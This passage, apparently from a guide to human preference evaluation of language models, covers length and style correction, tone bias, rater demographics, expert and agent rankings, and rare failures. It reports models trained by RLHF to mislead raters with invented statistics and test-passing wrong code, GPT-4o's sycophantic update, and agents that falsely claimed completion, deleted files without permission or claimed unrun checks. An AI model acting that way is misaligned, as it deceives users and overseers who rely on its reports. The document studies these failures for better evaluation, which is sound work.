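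The correction changed the ranks of several models in August 2024:

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

With style control, three models that had shared sixth place ended up 14 places apart. The text ranking that LMSYS started now applies style control by default, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes it for the company's own ranking.

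A developer with only two versions can run the same regression, but only if each version sometimes writes the longer answer. In the first example, with 1,000 judgements, the new version wins 540 of the 900 comparisons where its answer is longer and 40 of the 100 where it is shorter. The log-odds of winning are +0.405 in the first group and −0.405 in the second. Their average is zero, so the corrected win rate is 50 percent and length explains the whole lead.

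That correction relies heavily on the 100 prompts where the new version gave the shorter answer. The 95 percent interval is about 45 to 55 percent for the corrected win rate and 55 to 61 percent for the uncorrected one, so the developer would need almost three times as many judgements to estimate the corrected rate as precisely as the uncorrected one. If the new version's answers were longer by the same proportion on every prompt, no number of judgements could separate the effect of length from the effect of the version.

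Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, made a similar correction to AlpacaEval, whose model judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers fit the formula

log-odds that the model wins = strength + φ × tanh(*L*/σ) + instruction effect

Here *L* is the model's length minus the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length. The tanh function levels off, so each extra sentence counts for less as the gap widens. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The corrected win rate is the predicted chance of winning with the length term set to zero, averaged over all the instructions.

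They tested the correction by asking the same models for concise answers or for as much detail as possible:

| Model and measure | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, uncorrected | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, uncorrected | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers by at least 14 points in either direction. Correcting for length also changed the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8 to 30.2 percent.

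The rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, but the rise may be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet correct its votes for style, so the rise, if real, suggests that the model judge overvalued length even more than Arena's voters did.

Developers can also exploit a correction for length. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The correction treated the losses as an effect of short answers and raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Adding a penalty on large length effects lowered the corrected rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

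A more basic objection is that some length and structure is real quality. Showing the steps of a solution makes it longer but easier to check, and numbering the steps of a recipe makes it easier to follow. LMSYS acknowledges that its data cannot separate length from the quality that comes with it. If longer answers are on average more complete, the formula counts the benefit of completeness as style, and an answer that adds a necessary warning gets too little credit for it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that raters' quality scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem.

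A developer should report both the uncorrected and the corrected win rate. The uncorrected rate measures how often people choose a version's answers as users would receive them, and the corrected rate estimates how often they would choose them if the styles matched. To test whether length itself causes the preference, the developer can have each version write a short and a long answer to every prompt, then assign the pairings at random. LMSYS planned randomised trials for this reason.

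### Tone and earlier conversation

Arena later extended style control to emojis and tone. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

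When the correction also included tone and emojis, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell in the ranking, and Anthropic's more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. These votes do not establish that cheerfulness caused the wins, since better answers may also be more cheerful. Still, a 64 percent win rate is a larger advantage than the best of Frick and colleagues' nine variants had over its starting model. A change of tone could therefore hide the effects of a developer's other changes.

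An answer's position and the earlier conversation can also influence raters. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since March 2026 the site has turned 10 percent of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry formula.

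Shuffling the answers cancels out raters' preference for the one on the left, but not their preference for answers from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation. A developer may therefore give itself an advantage if it compares its assistant with a competitor's on conversations where its own assistant wrote those replies. Having both companies' models write the earlier replies, as Meta did for Llama 2, reduces the problem.

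### Confident answers hide their errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether confident wording makes factual errors harder to notice. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority, and collected answers without any such instruction for comparison. Crowd workers marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers that each group marked as wrong, leaving out refusals:

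| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Misuse of the request, crowd | Misuse of the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

"Misuse of the request" means the answer changed or misrepresented information in the prompt. For both kinds of error, the crowd workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. The workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most, even though the workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

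The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between the styles' rates of 12.5 and 24.6 percent could be due to chance. The gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent for the same style is too large to be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they expected to find. The cautious answers may have had a lower error rate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

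A developer might respond by asking raters about accuracy separately, because one overall verdict can hide a loss of accuracy. In an earlier experiment in the same study, factual errors lowered the overall quality score much less than refusals did.

Raters do not fully separate accuracy from overall quality. When Hosking and colleagues showed some answers next to the wrong prompt, raters marked more factual errors in them, although the mismatch should have made the answers irrelevant but no less factual. People who first checked an answer for errors also gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than did people asked only about quality. If the developer wants to know what ordinary users would choose, different people should judge preference and accuracy. Hosking and colleagues also recommend using trained and well-motivated raters, but they did not test how much this would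 help.

### Errors that raters cannot catch in time

Training on human approval can make errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, were given the passage and had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had 10 minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct. They could run the program on test cases they wrote themselves.

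For each task, evaluators judged a model's answers to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were seeing. The researchers trained the model for the reading task once with a reward model that learned from earlier evaluators' verdicts on similar arguments, and once with a reward model that learned from votes on Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest test cases, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

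| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the models were hardly more often correct. With the first reward, the evaluators' verdicts became less accurate than chance. The evaluators still used the full 3 minutes on the reading task after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become lazier. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their remaining errors misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward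 caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and some cited invented statistics. The programming model, after RLHF, wrote more tangled code that still passed the evaluators' tests. On one problem, the evaluator had more reason to approve the worse program. The program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set, while the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

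The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators judged one answer at a time instead of comparing two. The programming reward also resembled the evaluators' checks so closely that the model was practically training for the evaluation. The result with Arena votes is more worrying for developers, because many of them train on similar general preference data.

Held-out prompts do not prevent this, because the reward model and the raters can share a weakness even if they never see the same prompt. New raters do not solve the problem either. InstructGPT's success with newly hired contractors rules out one group's peculiar tastes as the explanation, but not errors that nearly everyone misses.

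More time should help on tasks like the reading one, where groups of three to five readers without a time limit had established the correct answers. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so they do not show how much time is enough. If a judgement took 30 minutes instead of 7, confirming a 60 percent win rate would cost about $4,600 instead of the $1,070 estimated earlier. Experience alone was not enough, since the evaluators knew Python and some had entered programming competitions. Raters could also use software that suggests test cases or criticises an answer, but Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tried such aids on subtle, misleading errors.

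### Adding fact checks to the votes

On July 14, 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. According to Arena, a program extracts claims that can be checked online from a sample of answers. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these estimates using claims whose truth it has already established. By launch, Arena had checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons. Answers contained five checkable claims on average, and 87 percent of claims were true. If errors occurred independently, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim, so voters could miss many errors.

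Let *q*_A be the average probability of truth over all of A's claims, and *q*_B the same for B. The factual result of the comparison is

*f* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*q*_A − *q*_B)/τ))

This is 0.5 for equally truthful answers and approaches 1 as A's advantage grows. Arena chooses τ so that the factual results vary as much as the votes do. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the comparison counts as a tie when those claims are true overall and as a loss for that answer when they are false. Arena then looks for the scores that minimise

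(1 − *w*) × error in predicting votes + *w* × error in predicting factual results

with *w* set to 0.25, plus a small penalty that keeps the scores stable.

With only two models, and with each error averaged over its own comparisons, the fitted win rate is a weighted average of the vote and factual results. A model that wins 55 percent of votes but averages 35 percent on factual results gets 0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 35 = 50 percent, so its lead disappears. In the November 2026 ranking, the first model's lead over the tenth corresponded to a win rate of about 54 percent. An average factual result of 39 percent against the tenth would erase that lead. A weight of one quarter can therefore considerably change the order of closely matched models.

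Most of the models that voters like best lose points as the weight on facts increases. At launch, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between its preference and factuality scores, so a developer cannot assume that the version people prefer is also more accurate.

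The factual score has its own bias towards answers that make few claims. Because it averages over claims, an answer with nine true claims and one false one scores lower than an answer with a single true claim. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives this as the reason for not setting the weight to 100 percent. The adjustment still applies only when visitors select it, and it depends on the search agents, which can make mistakes like any model judge.

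Style control reduces the credit an answer gets for its presentation, whether or not the presentation hides errors. Fact-checking looks for the errors directly, but it covers only claims that a search can settle. An answer that praises a user's bad business plan may contain no such claim, and the user may still prefer it.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and quickly withdrew it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

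The update changed how OpenAI used customer feedback, ChatGPT's memory of a user and newer data, among other things. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback probably made the problem worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

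OpenAI then ran the combined model through offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of chat, personality and skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions in normal use, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

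The model had good numbers, and OpenAI released it despite a few testers' misgivings. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training. A larger test would have estimated users' approval more precisely without revealing why they approved. OpenAI has not published the test's size or results, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly users preferred the update.

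The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT adds to conversations. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI now says that behaviour problems, including sycophancy and deception, can block a release even when A/B tests look good. It committed to blocking releases on qualitative signals such as testers' unease, but did not say how much unease would outweigh favourable numbers. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models before launch. A sycophancy test makes the decision easier because it measures the problem directly. Evaluators could, for instance, write a few hundred prompts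 in which the user states a mistaken opinion, then count how often each version agrees.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, blamed short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Most preference comparisons are also short-term, because raters choose between two answers within minutes. A rater may enjoy a flattering reply to one question, but a person who relies on the assistant for months may come to distrust its praise or act on bad advice.

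## How far does a result carry over to other people, prompts and tasks?

A win rate is an average over particular people and particular prompts, so it can change, or even reverse, when a model meets other people or other prompts. This would be true even if every rater judged carefully and without bias. If an evaluator sorts the raters into groups and the prompts into categories, then

overall win rate = Σ share(*g*, *c*) × win rate(*g*, *c*)

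where share(*g*, *c*) is the proportion of judgements that come from group *g* on category *c*. The shares depend on whom the evaluator recruits and which prompts they judge. They reveal nothing about the models.

### The mix of prompts

Suppose model A beats model B on 58 percent of general prompts but on only 40 percent of coding prompts. The winner then depends on how many of the prompts ask for code:

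| Where the prompts come from | Share of code | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 10% | 56.2% |
| Evaluator's test set | 30% | 52.6% |
| Tool for programmers | 80% | 43.6% |

Model A leads when code makes up less than about 44 percent of prompts. The evaluator's figure of 52.6 percent would therefore mislead a company choosing a model for programmers.

An evaluator can recalculate the win rate for a different mix, as in the Command A example, but the result is less precise. If *w*ᵢ is the share of category *i* in the new mix and *n*ᵢ is the number of judgements on it,

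effective number of judgements ≈ 1 / Σ(*w*ᵢ²/*n*ᵢ)

Reweighting 700 judgements on general prompts and 300 on code to match the programmers' tool gives a result only as precise as about 457 judgements collected in the right proportions. Reweighting also can't make up for kinds of prompts missing from the test set. If all the coding prompts are short exercises, it can't show how the models handle a company's ten-year-old program.

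Real rankings also change with the mix of tasks. Arena ranks agents as well, meaning models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as web search or a command line. In August 2026, after analysing more than 1.7 million sessions, it divided this ranking into three overlapping categories for office work, chat and code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led overall and for office work at its High setting, and it led for chat at its Max setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led for code. Claude Opus 4.7 was eighth overall but third for chat, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each ranked more than twenty places lower for chat than for code. Arena bases these ranks on what happens during each session instead of on votes between two answers, but the overall rank is still an average over tasks. Office work made up 69 percent of the tasks, which may help to explain why the leader for office work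 also led overall.

For a developer who wants to know how a model will do in use, Lee recommends varied, open-ended prompts instead of curated ones.

### Who the raters are

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) measures how much preferences differ between groups of people. Its project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain and covers 28 models and 22 demographic groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. The conference abstract gives 21,352 participants and 27 models, presumably from an earlier stage of the project. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and gains if developers worry about who their raters are.

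Each participant chose a topic and wrote messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie on five questions about task performance, communication style, conversational flow, trust and safety, and the overall winner. The median session took about 15 minutes and the pay was £9 an hour, so wages came to about £2.25 per comparison, or about £54,000 for the roughly 24,000 comparisons.

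Preferences differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the older group in both countries. It also ranked first overall, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models.

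Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so chance alone would move some ranks. But the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance should affect age, ethnicity and politics about equally, and it doesn't explain why age stands out. Differences in topic might explain part of the difference. If older participants asked more about health, for example, some of the apparent effect of age would be an effect of the prompts.

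HUMAINE compared models from different companies, and age groups may disagree less about two versions of the same assistant. A developer can check by calculating each group's win rate separately, but this takes many more judgements than finding an overall winner. Detecting a 10-point difference between two groups' win rates with 90 percent power takes about 525 decisive judgements from each group. Detecting an overall win rate of 60 percent, which is 10 points above an even split, takes only 263 in total.

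### Weighting raters to a population

If groups disagree and the panel contains too many people from one of them, the evaluator can give each group the weight it has in the population of interest. Suppose 10,000 raters, each giving one decisive judgement, compare models A and B:

| Age | Share of raters | Share of population | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 50% | 30% | 58% |
| 35–54 | 35% | 33% | 50% |
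| 55 and over | 15% | 37% | 42% |

A's unweighted win rate is 52.8 percent (95 percent interval 51.8 to 53.8), which seems to be a secure lead, but weighting removes it. The weighted win rate is 49.4 percent (48.3 to 50.6). The second interval is wider because each of the few older raters counts for more. The formula for effective sample size gives about 7,100 for the 10,000 judgements.

Petrova and colleagues use a more elaborate version, because a participant belongs to several groups at once. They extend the Bradley–Terry model so that it also predicts ties:

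P(A wins) = *e*^η / *Z*, P(tie) = ν / *Z*, P(B wins) = *e*^−η / *Z*

where *Z* = *e*^η + *e*^−η + ν. A's advantage, η, is the difference between the two models' general scores plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The number ν determines how common ties are. Once a program has fitted the scores and adjustments to all the verdicts, the researchers average each model's adjustments according to census figures and add the result to its general score.

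An evaluator making a claim about the public should weight raters to match the census, while a company whose customers are mostly students should weight them to match those students. Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the evaluator has recorded. People over 55 who take paid online studies may be more comfortable with computers than others their age, and giving them more weight doesn't change that. Weighting also can't represent groups with no raters, and HUMAINE has none from outside two English-speaking countries.

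HUMAINE's weights adjust the mix of people but not the mix of prompts. A model judge classified 71.5 percent of the conversations as requests for information and only 2.4 percent as technical assistance. The ranking may therefore represent American and British adults fairly well but still be a poor guide for someone who needs help with software.

Participants declared a tie in 10 percent of overall verdicts but in 65 percent of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. Getting the same number of decisive verdicts on trust, ethics and safety therefore takes more than two and a half times as many participants. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been equally safe, or that the conversations gave people little to judge. A question about cooking doesn't show how either model would respond to a user who wants to hurt someone, however many participants ask one.

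### Volunteers, paid raters and users

Arena's voters are volunteers, and people who enjoy testing chatbots may differ from people who use them for everyday tasks, such as writing to a landlord. With a paid panel, the evaluator can recruit set numbers of people by age or occupation, but they may have no real need for the answers, and some will do as little as possible. HUMAINE used a program to warn participants who sent single words or copied messages, and removed those who got three warnings (under 1.6 percent of the sample).

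Users doing their own work know what they wanted and can often find out whether an answer helped, but only some of them give feedback. Suppose a model succeeds at 80 percent of tasks, and 5 percent of satisfied users press "approve" while 10 percent of dissatisfied users press "disapprove". Recorded approval is then 67 percent. If a friendlier version succeeds equally often but gets 8 percent of satisfied users to press "approve", recorded approval rises to 76 percent.

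A strong result can hold up with different raters. Scale AI's Showdown ranking has 26 entries, each with between about 7,400 and 23,800 votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the winner in HUMAINE, shares third place there and ranks above every other entry from August 2025 or earlier. The model therefore did well with two groups of raters and against two sets of competitors, though the smaller differences between other models might not have carried over so well.

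The same table lists two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The chat version is tied for first, and the version set to medium reasoning effort is eleventh. A company that needs a model for long calculations can't assume the chat version is better at them, because the voters may have asked for something quite different.

### Expert work

For professional work, the evaluator needs raters who can tell a good legal memo or engineering drawing from a bad one. OpenAI recruited such people for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each of 44 occupations. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

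OpenAI used 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, for human comparisons. Other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked the deliverables without being told who or what had made them. The experts could sometimes have guessed, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its name. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model.

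OpenAI's experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, about as often as the raters in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* agreed on ordinary chat answers. Professional experience therefore doesn't remove disagreement, perhaps because the experts also considered style, format and relevance.

In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 percent of its deliverables rated as good as the professional's or better. Ties count as full successes in this figure, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several newer models since, so the scores are mainly useful for illustrating the method.

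The winner depended on the format. Claude led for PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, where layout matters, and GPT-5 led for plain text. The mix of occupations also differs between formats, so layout may not be the whole reason. Results for a single occupation are much less certain than the overall result. Each model has 45 comparisons per occupation, which would give a margin of error of about 15 points if they were independent. The margin is probably larger, because all 45 come from the same five tasks.

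Small changes in how people use the model also mattered. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the requests to an average of 42 percent of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find the data. Its win rate rose by 5 points when OpenAI told it to check its work thoroughly, including by looking at images of the finished pages. A developer should therefore test a model with the tools and instructions that customers will have, and with requests as vague as theirs.

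#### Is it still cheap?

Expert comparisons cost much more than chat comparisons. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86 at the median wage for the occupation. At that price, the 329 judgements needed to confirm a 60 percent win rate with 20 percent ties would cost about $28,000, compared with $1,070 for chat. Confirming a 55 percent win rate would cost about $113,000. These estimates are rough, since later reviews of the same task should go faster and highly experienced people charge more than the median.

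Comparing two versions of a model once on each of the 220 tasks would cost about $19,000 and take about 400 hours of experts' time. If there were no ties, this would reliably detect a win rate of about 61 percent or more. That might be worth the money before a major release, but few teams would want to repeat it for every experimental version. OpenAI built an automated grader partly for this reason, though it still recommends human experts.

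The time needed for review also affects what a win rate means to a customer. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who lets the model try once, checks the result and redoes the whole task if it is not good enough. The expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × professional's own time

where *w* is the model's win rate against professionals, without ties. The average professional needed 404 minutes for a task. With GPT-5's win rate of 39 percent and about 4 minutes for the model, the total is 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, a saving of 11 percent. With GPT-4o's win rate of 12.5 percent, the professional would have finished sooner without the model. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every loss as useless, whereas the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing deliverables was that they were acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

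### Code has to run

Two programs can look equally good when read as code but behave very differently when run. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a site where visitors run both models' programs before voting. They can click through the web page, play the game or edit the code. The site shows the two programs together once both are ready, so that voters don't reward speed. In one example, two models wrote code for a photo gallery. It was hard to choose between them by reading the code, but running it showed that only one displayed a proper grid of pictures.

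The site recorded more than 14,000 conversations in five months. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from visitors who had exchanged at least two rounds of messages and run some code. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest, and they still did when the researchers counted only pairs of programs in the same language or only pairs that ran in the same environment, such as a web page or a game engine. The top of this ranking carried over fairly well between kinds of programming.

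Some less common languages were exceptions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, for example, had the highest win rate for Rust. But Zhuo and colleagues included any model with at least three conversations in a language, so a result for a rare language may be based on very few votes.

As evidence that running code helps, the researchers had 15 model judges predict the human votes with and without the programs' output. Thirteen were more accurate with the output, including GPT-4o, which rose from 54.6 to 63.8 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the voters had seen the output, and seeing it too gives a judge an advantage in predicting their choices. A direct test would have some people vote after reading the code and others after running it, then check both groups' votes against an exhaustive set of tests.

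Visitors who run a program also see only the results of what they try. For example, a login page can look perfect but store passwords unsafely. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs they judged but still approved many wrong ones.

### Agents and the steps between

A person who reads only an agent's final message sees very little of what the agent did. In one week of 2026, sessions on Arena's site averaged about 16.5 tool calls, and 32 percent ended with at least 128,000 tokens of model input. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 96,000 words, or more than six hours of reading. The agent may have deleted a file or skipped a test without reporting it in the final message.

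Agents' reports of their own work can also be false. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. A rater who compared only the final messages would probably have preferred the false report of success to an honest report of failure.

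People can still compare two agents side by side if each agent works on its own copy of the same computer. *Computer Agent Arena* used this method to collect 2,201 votes on 12 agents and found that some of them ranked in the opposite order on fixed benchmarks. That is only about 33 votes for each possible pair of agents, so some of the reversals could be due to chance. Side-by-side comparison is also impractical for much real work, because a user doesn't want two agents to send the same email or change the same database.

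The ranking of agents that Arena (2026) introduced in June therefore doesn't use pairs. The site assigns a model at random to each session, and users work on their own tasks with that model. Arena then measured five things in the record of the session:

- whether the user marked the task as a success or a failure
- whether the user praised the work more often than they complained
- whether the agent put mistakes right when the user pointed them out
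- how many attempts the agent needed to recover from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

For each of these signals,

net improvement = average result with this model − average result over all models, weighted equally

and the ranking used the average over the five signals. Because Arena assigns models at random, all of them get equally difficult tasks on average, and a difference in results comes from the models themselves. The price is that no two models attempt the same task, so differences in difficulty add noise. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 60 to 62 percent takes about 12,500 sessions per model. Arena can afford this, with 128,244 sessions in a single week, but most developers could not do so before release.

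The first three signals depend on what users notice and choose to report, so they are open to the same errors as votes. A user may still press the approve button when an agent falsely claims to have finished. The last two depend on the computer's responses and are harder to fake, but an agent whose commands all succeed can still produce the wrong report.

Arena revised the signals on November 18, 2026 and introduced a new index for agents. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and more than a million sessions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the next model by 107 points.

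Arena also publishes the cost of each task, which voters have no reason to consider when they compare two free answers. In Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, Claude Opus 5.5 has a net improvement of 20.4 percent at a median cost of $6.17 per task, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has 13.7 percent at $0.75. A customer who pays for every task might reasonably choose GPT-6.1 Sol.

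### Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose a new version gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a thousand. The chance that none of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts triggers the failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With fewer prompts or a rarer failure, the chance of missing it is higher:

| How often the model fails | Missed with 300 prompts | Missed with 1,000 prompts | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
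|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | under 0.01% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 90% | 30,000 |

These figures assume that raters recognise the failure. If they notice only half of the cases, they have a 61 percent chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand failure entirely in a test of 1,000 prompts. An assistant that handles a million conversations each day would produce about 1,000 of these failures daily.

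Even when a rare failure turns up in the test, it barely affects the win rate. Suppose the new version gives dangerous advice on one prompt in a thousand, loses all of those comparisons, and would otherwise win 55 percent of the time. Its win rate falls to 0.999 × 55 = 54.945 percent. Detecting a fall that small would take about 8.6 million judgements, even if the evaluator knew the original 55 percent exactly. An evaluator who wants to find such failures should have raters report them separately, and should read the reports instead of averaging them.

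A win rate also doesn't measure how bad a loss is. OpenAI asked more experts to examine the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's in GDPval. They rated roughly 3 percent of these as catastrophic, a category that included insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. That is at most about 2 percent of all GPT-5's deliverables.

Records of real use can provide a larger sample than a panel of raters can. Arena (2026) introduced an Alignment Index on October 8, based on 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the index measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

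If the sessions were spread evenly, each model had about 3,300, enough for a 96 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure at least once. Comparing models takes far more sessions. Arena would need about 31,000 with each model to show that one fails twice per thousand sessions and the other only once. Such records also arrive only after people have started using the model, and some of them may already have lost files.

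Before release, it is better to look for the failure where it is likely to occur. If the dangerous advice comes up only when users ask about doses of medicine, and those questions make up 5 percent of conversations, then the model fails on one in fifty such questions. Testing about 150 of them gives a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure, which would take 3,000 ordinary prompts. The developer can then multiply the failure rate on dose questions by 5 percent to estimate the rate in normal use.

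Some failures show up only when a prompt sets up a whole situation. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) uses 904 scenarios to test honesty, safety, manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (whether a model accepts correction) and scheming (whether it secretly works against the people in charge of it). The scenarios give a model conflicting instructions, simulated tools or a user who keeps pushing over several messages, and human raters checked that they were realistic. A model that fails in 10 percent of these scenarios will fail less often in ordinary conversations, since most users never put it under that kind of pressure. But running two versions of a model through the same scenarios allows a direct comparison on failures that ordinary chat prompts would seldom bring out.

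Developers therefore need targeted tests for dangerous requests, manipulation over a long conversation, and agents that act without permission or hide their actions. They also need them for faults that users enjoy, as OpenAI learned from GPT-4o's flattery. An ordinary preference comparison is adequate for safety behaviour that is both common and visible, such as whether the assistant refuses harmless requests or lectures people who ask about alcohol, provided the test set contains enough of those requests.

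## What happens when developers select models by the comparison?

When a developer tests many variants of a model by preference comparison and keeps the winner, the winner's score is probably too high, because part of its lead came from lucky judgements that will not carry over to a new test. Over months, repeated training and selection can also move the model closer to what one group of raters likes on one kind of prompt, so its win rate may rise without the model becoming more useful to anyone else.

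### Choosing the luckiest variant

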